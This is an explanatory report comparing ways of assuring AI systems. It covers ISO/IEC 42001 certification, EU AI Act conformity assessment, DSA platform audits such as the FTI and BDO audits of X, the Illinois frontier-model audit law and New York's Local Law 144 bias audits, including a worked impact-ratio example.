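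ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 because auditors who can examine a quality or security system may know little about AI. According to NABCB's checklist, each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand topics such as bias, data quality and impact assessment.

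A year of AI work should be enough to follow a vendor's test records, but it may not be enough to notice that the vendor chose a poor test. The requirements for team leaders are also temporarily weaker. A leader should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but too few people have done so, so for up to two years after 2025 three information security audits are accepted instead.

ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits. Certifiers can't outsource the certification audits to another firm. If a client wants to withhold source code or raw data, the certifier must decide whether it can still do an adequate audit, and refuse to go ahead if it can't.

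In a final draft from January 2025, ISO/IEC set a formula for the length of the audit based on how many people work on the AI system over its life, with adjustments for other factors. Staff numbers are a reasonable guide to how many people an auditor needs to interview, but a worse one to how much harm the software can do, since a team of ten could build a model that ranks millions of applicants.

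National accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow these rules. On NABCB's checklist, which covers the first part of the check, the certifier writes down which of its procedures meets each clause, and NABCB's assessors mark the clause yes or no and add comments. Staff from an accreditation body can also observe a certifier's audit. The certifier needs its own management system, with internal audits and management reviews. The accreditation body examines how the certifier works, and the certifier examines how the vendor works, but none of these rules requires anyone except the vendor to test the software.

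Accreditation is generally voluntary, so a firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without it. Some accreditation is also very recent. According to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025), a BSI press release, the UK Accreditation Service accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, BSI, in November 2025. BSI also has accreditation from the Dutch equivalent. Some accredited certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced one in November 2024, eight months before that standard came out.

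There seems to be no reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates or of the certifiers accredited to issue them. ISO's annual survey is the usual source for such figures, but ISO/IEC 42001 isn't among the 16 standards covered in *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of the results by the certifier GlobalSTD. The summary shows about 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001, 676,000 for the environmental standard ISO 14001 and 97,000 for ISO/IEC 27001. Demand for the AI certificate comes partly from large customers. Microsoft requires some suppliers to have it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*.

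### A certificate for the ranking software

Suppose the vendor of the ranking software holds an accredited certificate, and an employer is deciding whether to buy.

The employer can't tell from the certificate how accurate the software is, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require any particular level of accuracy. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the relevant control requires a company to document how it will verify and validate its system and to specify criteria, which the company chooses itself. Two vendors might both measure the share of recommended applicants whom recruiters go on to rate as suitable. One might set a target of 60% and reach 62%, while the other sets a target of 90% and reaches 85%. Both can get certificates if they measure properly and respond to the results, but only the second vendor has to explain a missed objective to its auditor, even though its software did much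 better on this measure.

The certificate may not cover the ranking software at all. If the vendor also makes an assistant that schedules interviews, its certificate might read, "Development and support of the interview-scheduling assistant at the Manchester office, under statement of applicability version 2." A salesperson could still truthfully tell the employer that the company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The rules in NABCB's checklist forbid clients to imply that a certificate covers activities outside its scope, or that the certifier has certified a product, but the employer is safer reading the certificate than relying on the sales pitch.

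The certificate has to state its scope, and an employer can learn a good deal from it:

- The name and address show which company, and which of its sites, the auditors looked at. The model's developers might work for a different subsidiary.
- The scope should describe the activities, products and services. "Development" of the ranking software and "use of AI in internal operations" are very different things to have managed well. AWS's certificate, when it was announced, covered four named services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A customer who used another AWS service would have learned little from it.
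- The version of the statement of applicability identifies the list of controls that the auditors worked from. The list itself isn't on the certificate, so the employer has to ask for it, and should look first at what the vendor excluded and why.
- The dates show whether the certificate is current, and the certifier must confirm its status to anyone who asks. An accreditation mark shows who checked the certifier. For certifiers under the UK Accreditation Service, UKAS's *Certification Body accreditation* also lists rules on uploading data to an international database.

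Even with a perfect scope statement, the vendor's certificate doesn't cover how the employer uses the software or establish whether either company complies with the law. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that certification doesn't automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act.

### Whether good management makes good software

None of this would matter much if well-managed companies reliably made good systems, because the certificate would then be indirect evidence about the software. That link is plausible. A vendor that has to name someone responsible for complaints will probably hear about more problems, and one that has to record its responses will probably fix more of them. An annual visit from an outside assessor gives managers a reason to keep this up after their initial enthusiasm fades.

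A company can satisfy the auditors with modest objectives and orderly records and still have a poor ranking model. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a method for assessing AI that controls physical machines. The method keeps the auditor's finding on whether the company meets ISO/IEC 42001 and adds a separate diagnosis of the technical system, because the certificate doesn't show that a deployed system is safe or secure.

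Researchers have been able to test the link for older certificates, with mixed results. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared companies in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't, studying nearly 1,000 in total. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster in sales, employment and average earnings. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. These outcomes are good for the companies and their staff, but they don't measure whether the products improved.

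In *The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, Terlaak and King (2006) followed American manufacturing plants over 11 years. They found that certified plants grew faster after certification, but that improvements in their operations didn't account for it. The increase in growth was larger where buyers had more trouble finding out about suppliers. This suggests that plants gained customers because buyers found the certificates reassuring, whether or not the plants had changed.

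The most encouraging result concerns ISO 14001. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for each facility's past emissions and compliance record. Pollution is close to an outcome that outsiders care about, and ISO 14001, like the AI standard, lets companies set their own objectives.

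In all three studies, companies chose whether to seek a certificate. Those that did may already have had better managers, and researchers can only adjust for differences that somebody recorded. There is also reason to expect less from ISO/IEC 42001 than from ISO 14001. A factory's emissions are the same kind of quantity whoever measures them, and American regulators were already collecting figures. But a vendor of software that ranks applicants chooses what counts as an error, and no regulator keeps a general register of how many good applicants the software rejects.

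No comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 seems to exist yet. The standard is only three years old, and even AWS, an early adopter, won't complete its first three-year certification cycle until late 2027. A useful study would measure the same kinds of error at certified vendors and similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. It would need access to systems that vendors mostly keep private.

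Defenders of governance assessments can reply that tests of outcomes have serious gaps too, and that some failures show up only in how a company works. Suppose a fault makes the ranking software wrongly discard one application in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual file format. A tester who submits 2,000 typical applications has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the software ranks a million applications a year, it will wrongly discard about 100. With a channel for complaints and logs for tracing them, an engineer could find the fault even if the test missed it. Test results also apply only to the version tested. If the vendor replaces the model the following week, the employer depends on the vendor's procedure for checking changes.

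Other failures come from how a company is managed rather than from its software. *CEDAR-42001* applies its method to an incident in San Francisco in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and regulators accused the company of failing to tell them promptly about the dragging. A test of the car's driving might have revealed the driving problem, but it could not have revealed how Cruise's managers would deal with regulators afterwards.

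This is a good argument for managing AI carefully, but a weaker one for relying on the certificate. An auditor who visits once a year and takes samples can miss a neglected complaints channel just as easily as a tester can miss a rare fault. The employer can learn more by asking the vendor when it last found a problem through monitoring and what changed as a result. A vendor certified to ISO/IEC 42001 must keep records of its nonconformities and what it did about them, so it should be able to answer.

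## Conformity assessments: checking AI against the law

An employer can't learn from a vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whether the ranking software is legal. To find that out, somebody has to compare the software with a law. Legislators choose the criteria for this kind of assessment, and occasionally they leave little to the assessor's judgment. New York City's bias audit law, for example, prescribes the calculation. But most laws on AI use words such as "appropriate" and "effective", which somebody has to interpret before anyone can check whether a company complies.

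The EU's AI Act leaves that job mainly to standards bodies. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers large online platforms, left much of it to auditors, who mostly handed it back to the platforms. An Illinois law on the most advanced AI models leaves much of it to the models' developers.

### Who checks a high-risk system

The AI Act defines conformity assessment as demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* sets out. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. Some high-risk systems are parts of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The others are stand-alone systems in eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act.

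Software that ranks job applicants falls under employment, one of the eight, so the vendor assesses it itself, and nobody outside the company has to look at it before it goes on sale. The Act calls this internal control. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the software complies. Finally, it verifies that its design and development process matches the documentation. If the vendor is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and adds a CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.

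The alternative is an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by an EU country. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes how the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then monitors the management system. A company can normally choose its notified body. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the AI system, a public regulator takes that role, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page.

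| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in products that already need an outside check | The assessor that the product's own law requires |

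In seven of the eight stand-alone areas, the Act doesn't require an outside assessor, even for a system that helps decide who gets a loan or asylum. Guides for companies sometimes make the Act sound stricter. Agent Liability EU, for instance, says a notified body must assess all biometric systems. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43*, this is compulsory only if the standards don't exist, the provider didn't apply them in full, or the Commission published them with a restriction.

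The preamble to the Act defends this arrangement as suitable for an initial phase because product certifiers have little experience with AI. Vendors do have incentives to be careful, since they take on legal responsibility when they sign the declaration, and regulators can demand the documentation and impose fines. But a regulator needs some reason to ask for the documentation, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to give them one, because applicants rarely know how the software ranked them or why.

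### What the standards add

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If recruiters accept a vendor's recommendations 62% of the time, the vendor could decide that 62% is appropriate, and under internal control nobody else has to approve that decision beforehand.

Harmonised standards, which JTC 21 is drafting, are supposed to settle such questions. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is legally presumed to comply. A regulator can still try to show that the system breaks the law, and a vendor can still demonstrate compliance without following the standard.

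The standards also affect who does the checking. Until they exist, every stand-alone biometric system has to go to a notified body. Once they do, a company that applies them in full can assess itself, so finishing the standards will reduce the outside review that the law requires. This makes sense if the standards are precise enough to leave an outsider little to judge, but less so if they mostly list steps for a company to follow, a tendency the former chair of the drafting committee described.

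The committee was still working on the standards in February 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus has since given companies more time. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late. If they are, the Commission could issue its own "common specifications". Otherwise, companies would have to interpret the requirements themselves.

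The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period for older systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the AI Act, a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its provider changes the design significantly. A vendor that started selling its ranking software in November 2027 and made no significant design changes could therefore avoid the assessment for years.

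### Audits of the largest platforms

The DSA has required outside assessors from the start. Under Article 37, very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Many of the duties that auditors check concern AI, because recommender systems determine what people see on these platforms. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and according to the law firm Slaughter and May, it has to comply by January 2027.

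The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty. The Commission's rules for these audits, which EurLexa reproduces, define "positive" as reasonable assurance that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" also means the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion. The third option is "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

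That last rule makes the overall opinion almost useless for comparing platforms. According to the Dutch magazine Compact (2026), every first-round report in 2024 except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion. In the second round, 19 platforms received negative opinions, while Stripchat received a positive one and Snapchat a positive one with comments. Yet KPMG (2026), which audits some of these platforms, found that only 6% of second-round conclusions were negative, down from 11%. A platform with 60 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have about a 2% chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion.

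KPMG describes the change between rounds as a steady improvement. Whether platforms got any better depends on what the auditors measured them against.

### Who decides what "frequently" means

Platforms have to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, but the DSA doesn't specify how often that is. Holznagel, who reviewed most of the first audit reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), expected the auditors to interpret such words. But when EY audited Facebook, it copied the text of the law into its report as the audit criteria and added "management's definition" where Facebook had one. Under Facebook's definition, suspensions started at seven infringements in a year, with a 24-hour block. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

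The Commission's rules provide some support for this, because auditors must define their criteria based on information that includes the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this can only mean that auditors should use compatible measurements. Otherwise, they would be checking whether a platform complies with its own reading of the law, when Article 37 requires them to check whether it complies with the law. Auditors who interpreted the DSA for themselves would sometimes disagree, as judges do, and Holznagel would welcome that as a way of working out what the law requires. But a platform could then fail under one auditor and pass under another without changing anything.

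The vaguest duties are in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or children. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed how all 19 first-round audits handled these duties. Auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process and had its paperwork in order. For example, a platform must carry out an extra risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. At AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do one, but avoided the harder question of whether a particular launch had needed one.

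Auditors were also reluctant to judge algorithms. Holznagel found that EY, in its report on YouTube, expressly gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems, and that KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did compare YouTube's description of its recommender systems with the code, which could show whether the description was accurate but not whether the systems recommended harmful videos to teenagers.

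Auditors reached no conclusion on some duties. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might have evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. EY withheld conclusions on 14 provisions for Facebook for this reason, although it acknowledged that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel found no basis for this in Article 37. The auditors' reasoning could also apply to any audit, since someone else might always have evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. The practice leaves duties without an audit conclusion where a regulator already suspects a problem.

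### Two audits of X

X changed auditors between the first two rounds, so two firms have checked many of the same duties on one platform. FTI Consulting's report, which X published as *Independent Audit* (2024), covers August 2023 to August 2024. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers August 2024 to June 2025.

| Duty | FTI | BDO |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce content rules diligently and objectively, Article 14(4) | Positive with comments | Positive |
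| Report on content moderation, Article 15(1) | Negative | Positive |
| Explain the main criteria behind recommendations, Article 27(2) | Negative | Positive |
| Protect minors, Article 28(1) | Negative | Positive |
| Consider set factors in assessing systemic risks, Article 34(2) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Reduce systemic risks, Article 35(1) | Negative | No conclusion |

X may have improved between the two periods, but the auditors also applied different tests. Article 28(1) requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. FTI failed X because it relied on the age that users entered and had no strong way of verifying it. BDO checked that X automatically removed users under 13 and limited which advertisements it showed to users under 18. X redacted parts of BDO's description, but the published steps concern what X does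 once it knows a user's age. They don't include checking how X would recognise a 12-year-old who had entered a false date of birth.

FTI's test seems closer to the purpose of the law, but BDO could point out that under Article 28(3) platforms don't have to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether the law required age verification.

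The difference is harder to defend for Article 14(4), which requires platforms to enforce their content rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". FTI found that X appeared to treat accounts with large followings or "verified" status differently. BDO defined the phrase as "Performed in accordance with X's policies", inspected those policies, found language that supported fair enforcement, and gave a positive conclusion. Under that definition, X could enforce a biased policy consistently and pass. BDO worked under ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard that requires neutral criteria, but its report doesn't explain how this definition is neutral.

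Article 15(1) requires platforms to publish the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. FTI failed X partly because X's report had too little detail on this. None of the 11 steps BDO listed in its check of the same duty mentions accuracy or error rates.

FTI's audit had faults too. For several duties, it listed its sources of evidence where auditors must describe their criteria. It was also lenient in places. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its advertising repository, the "deceptive design" of its blue checkmark and its failure to give researchers access to public data, as the Law Society of Ireland's *X's €120 million fine a first under DSA* (2025) reports. FTI had failed X on deceptive design, mainly because X lacked a proper process for spotting it, but had given positive conclusions on researchers' access to data and on the advertising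 repository. It reached one of its conclusions on the repository after an automated query to it returned an error. The Commission may have had other evidence or looked at a different period. BDO, following the industry group's advice, reached no conclusion on any of the three.

Both auditors gave X a negative overall opinion, but for different reasons. FTI found that X had broken the law. BDO left ten provisions unexamined and wrote that its opinion would otherwise have been "Positive with comments".

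Since then, the Commission has taken over some of the interpretation, which makes it easier for auditors to overrule a client's reading of the law. It published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, just after the period that BDO examined. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their own practices with these guidelines. Pornhub still refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

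### Illinois and the developer's own framework

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) in July 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and puts its heaviest duties on large developers. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, these developers must create, implement, publish and annually update a framework that covers how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, their cybersecurity and internal governance, and the risks of using their models inside the company. The framework must also describe how they secure unreleased models and ensure that they follow the framework, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

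Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. DLA Piper (2026) describes this as the only US AI law with such a requirement. The auditor must have suitable experience and gets access to all necessary materials.

Lawyers describe the standard for these audits in two ways. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the auditor checks compliance with the Act's framework requirements, as does Wilson Sonsini. MS Law Group, writing before the governor signed the bill, described an audit of whether the developer follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps.

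Auditing a developer against the Act and auditing it against its own framework are probably much the same in practice. The Act requires a developer to implement its framework, so an auditor who checks compliance with the Act has to compare the framework with what the developer did. The developer provides most of what an auditor could measure on the subjects the Act lists.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to delaying release if the score exceeds 40%. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test and delayed release if required. But the developer chose the 40% threshold. If it should have been 10%, the auditor might report this as a material gap, or might treat the threshold as the developer's decision, as most DSA auditors did with platforms' definitions. A developer that expects a model to exceed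 the threshold can also raise it, though Skadden notes that the developer must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

This design makes sense partly because nobody knows with much confidence which test scores correspond to a serious risk, and a number in a statute could be out of date within a year. AI companies already publish safety promises that outsiders have had little way to check. An annual audit would make those promises harder to break, but it could also make companies reluctant to make specific promises, because vague ones are easier to keep.

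Other American proposals focus on the auditors. DLA Piper describes a discussion draft in Congress that would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit frontier developers. Virginia is studying a similar idea. Licensing might keep out incompetent auditors, but someone would still have to set the criteria that auditors apply.

### What "compliant" establishes

For most stand-alone systems under the AI Act, "compliant" will mean that the provider has examined its own system and declared that it meets the law. Like unaudited accounts, this declaration has not been independently checked. It is more informative if the provider followed a harmonised standard, because a buyer can look up what the standard requires. If a notified body was involved, an outsider has also examined the management system and the documentation. In either case, an employer that uses the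 software has its own legal duties, which the provider's declaration doesn't cover.

A positive conclusion in a DSA audit means an outside firm has reasonable assurance that the platform met a duty, as the auditor or the platform defined it, during the audited period. The Commission can still disagree. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports don't address whether companies keep their users safe. The reports aren't necessarily written for users. BDO, for example, wrote its report for X, the Commission and the national regulator, and accepts responsibility only to X.

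In Illinois, a clean audit should establish that a developer has a framework covering the required subjects and follows it. This is useful evidence that the company keeps its promises, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is low, because the law lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, according to Wilson Sonsini.

The Illinois design does have one advantage for outsiders, because the developer has to publish its framework. Anyone can read what the company promised and decide whether the promise was worth auditing. An employer buying ranking software in Europe may not be able to do the same, because the AI Act requires the vendor to show its technical documentation to regulators but not to customers.

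## Performance assessments: measuring what a system does

In a performance assessment, someone runs the system, or collects records of what it did in use, and measures the results. In other kinds of assessment, an assessor can certify a vendor's management, or check its documents against a law, without finding out how its ranking software treats applicants.

Somebody also has to decide which results to measure. New York City's rules require every auditor of hiring software to use the same formula. In a 2025 pilot in Singapore, companies and testers had to work out what to measure for each application. AIUC-1, a private certification for AI agents, relies on a large set of tests run by the company behind the standard.

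### New York's bias audit

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must make sure the audit is done. The vendor has no such duty but can hire an independent auditor itself, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

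The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not apply to an employer that gives the software's ranking and a recruiter's opinion equal weight, even if a competitor needs an audit for the same product.

For software that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, then divides it by the rate of the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. The auditor does this for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. If the software gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants instead of the selection rate.

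The employer must then publish a summary on its website that includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's number of applicants, rate and impact ratio, and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it on them.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 for women and keep using the software without violating Local Law 144. The employer might be breaking other laws against discrimination, for which four-fifths is a long-standing rule of thumb, but Local Law 144 only penalises employers for failing to have the audit done, publish the results or give the required notices. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts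 as a separate violation.

Leaving out a pass mark is defensible. A low ratio can have an innocent explanation, and because sensible measures of fairness can conflict, a fixed threshold would impose one of them on every job. But publishing a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, so the employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish.

### How much a ratio proves

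Suppose the ranking software selects 60 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 0.75. To judge whether luck could explain the gap, a statistician compares it with its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance if the software treated both groups alike. The software selected 35% of all applicants, so the standard error is:

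√(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.048

The gap of 0.10 is about 2.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time, so the gap is decent evidence of a real difference.

Now suppose the software selects 12 of 40 women and 16 of 40 men. The rates and the impact ratio are the same, but the standard error is 0.107, so the gap is about 0.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 40% of the time, so these figures are weak evidence of a real difference. Employers have to publish the number of applicants, so a reader could work this out, but few job seekers will.

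Groups in real audits can be smaller still. In a worked example in the city's rules, the software selected seven of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. That keeps some meaningless numbers out of the report, but an audit may then never detect discrimination against the smallest groups.

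Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If the software selected 39% of 50,000 women and 40% of 50,000 men, the gap would be more than three standard errors and almost certainly real. But the impact ratio would be 0.975, and few people would worry about it. A reader needs to know both the size of the difference and how likely it is to be due to chance. The department does not specify a test of statistical significance and leaves the matter to the auditor.

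### Pooled data and other problems

Many employers have too few applicants for a useful audit, so the rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data, even if it has plenty, or if it has never used the software. The employers in the pool can be hiring for completely different jobs. The following example shows what pooling can hide.

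| | Women selected | Men selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.50, for women |
| Employer B | 150 of 300 (50%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.90, for men |
| Pooled | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 175 of 400 (43.75%) | 0.97, for women |

Employer A selects women at half the rate of men, and the gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Employer B has three times as many applicants and slightly favours women. Both employers can publish the pooled ratio of 0.97. That figure correctly describes the software across its users, which may be useful to the vendor, but a woman applying to employer A would want the ratio for that employer alone.

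For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted it. Some employers also seemed to be publishing results from the same underlying analysis without saying so. The audits of HireVue's software posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington were likely examples.

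Comparing groups at the median can also hide differences among the highest scorers. Suppose the software scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and four women, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. Employers set their own cut-offs, which need not fall at the median. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report differences across the whole range of scores.

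Auditors also don't know the sex or race of many applicants, who may decline to give it, and the department doesn't let auditors guess. In the study, 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest impact ratios that the missing data would allow. The city's worked example can illustrate the method. The software selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. The auditor left out another 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the software rejected them, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 of 640 (27%), and the impact ratio would be 0.51. If the software selected all 250 instead, the ratio would be 1.27.

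The researchers acknowledge that those extremes are very unlikely. Under them, 70% of the published ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%, which is still high enough to make a published ratio of 0.85 hard to rely on.

When an employer has too little historical data, the auditor can use test data instead, and the department sets no requirements for that data. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. In some cases, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit would find very little bias in any software, because the scores come from the random number generator and not from the software.

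### Who publishes audits and who checks them

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) was the first systematic study of compliance. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of hiring software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

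The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that it didn't carry enough weight in their decisions for the law to apply. Outsiders can't distinguish these employers from those that ignored the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York but still used it elsewhere.

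In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. Employers had left out 20% of the ratios because the groups, mostly Indigenous, were too small. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, and possibly most, of the tools on the market fall below the threshold. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding an audit can be rational, because the researchers calculate that breaking the law costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

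In the later and larger sample, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This conflicts with the earlier result less than it appears to, because one audit can contain 23 ratios and is counted if any of them is low. Some of the low ratios were probably due to chance, since many of the groups were small. None came from comparing men with women overall. The 53% is therefore not the share of hiring software that discriminates, nor does nine in 386 prove that almost none does.

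In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, 75% never reached the department.

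*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the potential problems included the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence and the data they used. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's sample. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

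The department's reply isn't very reassuring, because a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most complaints get lost. It also took its 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Those lists contained only companies that had published an audit, so the review could find bad audits but not employers that never had one.

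Enforcement may now be getting tougher. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The extra staff would help enforce Local Law 144 most if they contacted employers that publish nothing and asked what software they use.

Despite its faults, the law has made some previously private information public. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise 116 audits because employers had to publish them with the underlying numbers. Nobody could do the same for a vendor's internal tests under the EU's AI Act.

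### Singapore's pilot

An impact ratio is useful when software selects or scores people. It is little help with a system that summarises medical records or answers customers' questions, because the output is text and can be wrong in many ways.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to work out how to test such systems. The pilot paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, across ten industries (Damazo-Santos, 2025, *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses*).

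The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists the requirements for the tests it covers. Every application had to use at least one large language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound. It had to be in use or heading for use, so prototypes didn't qualify. An outside organisation had to test the application itself, not just the company's processes or the underlying model.

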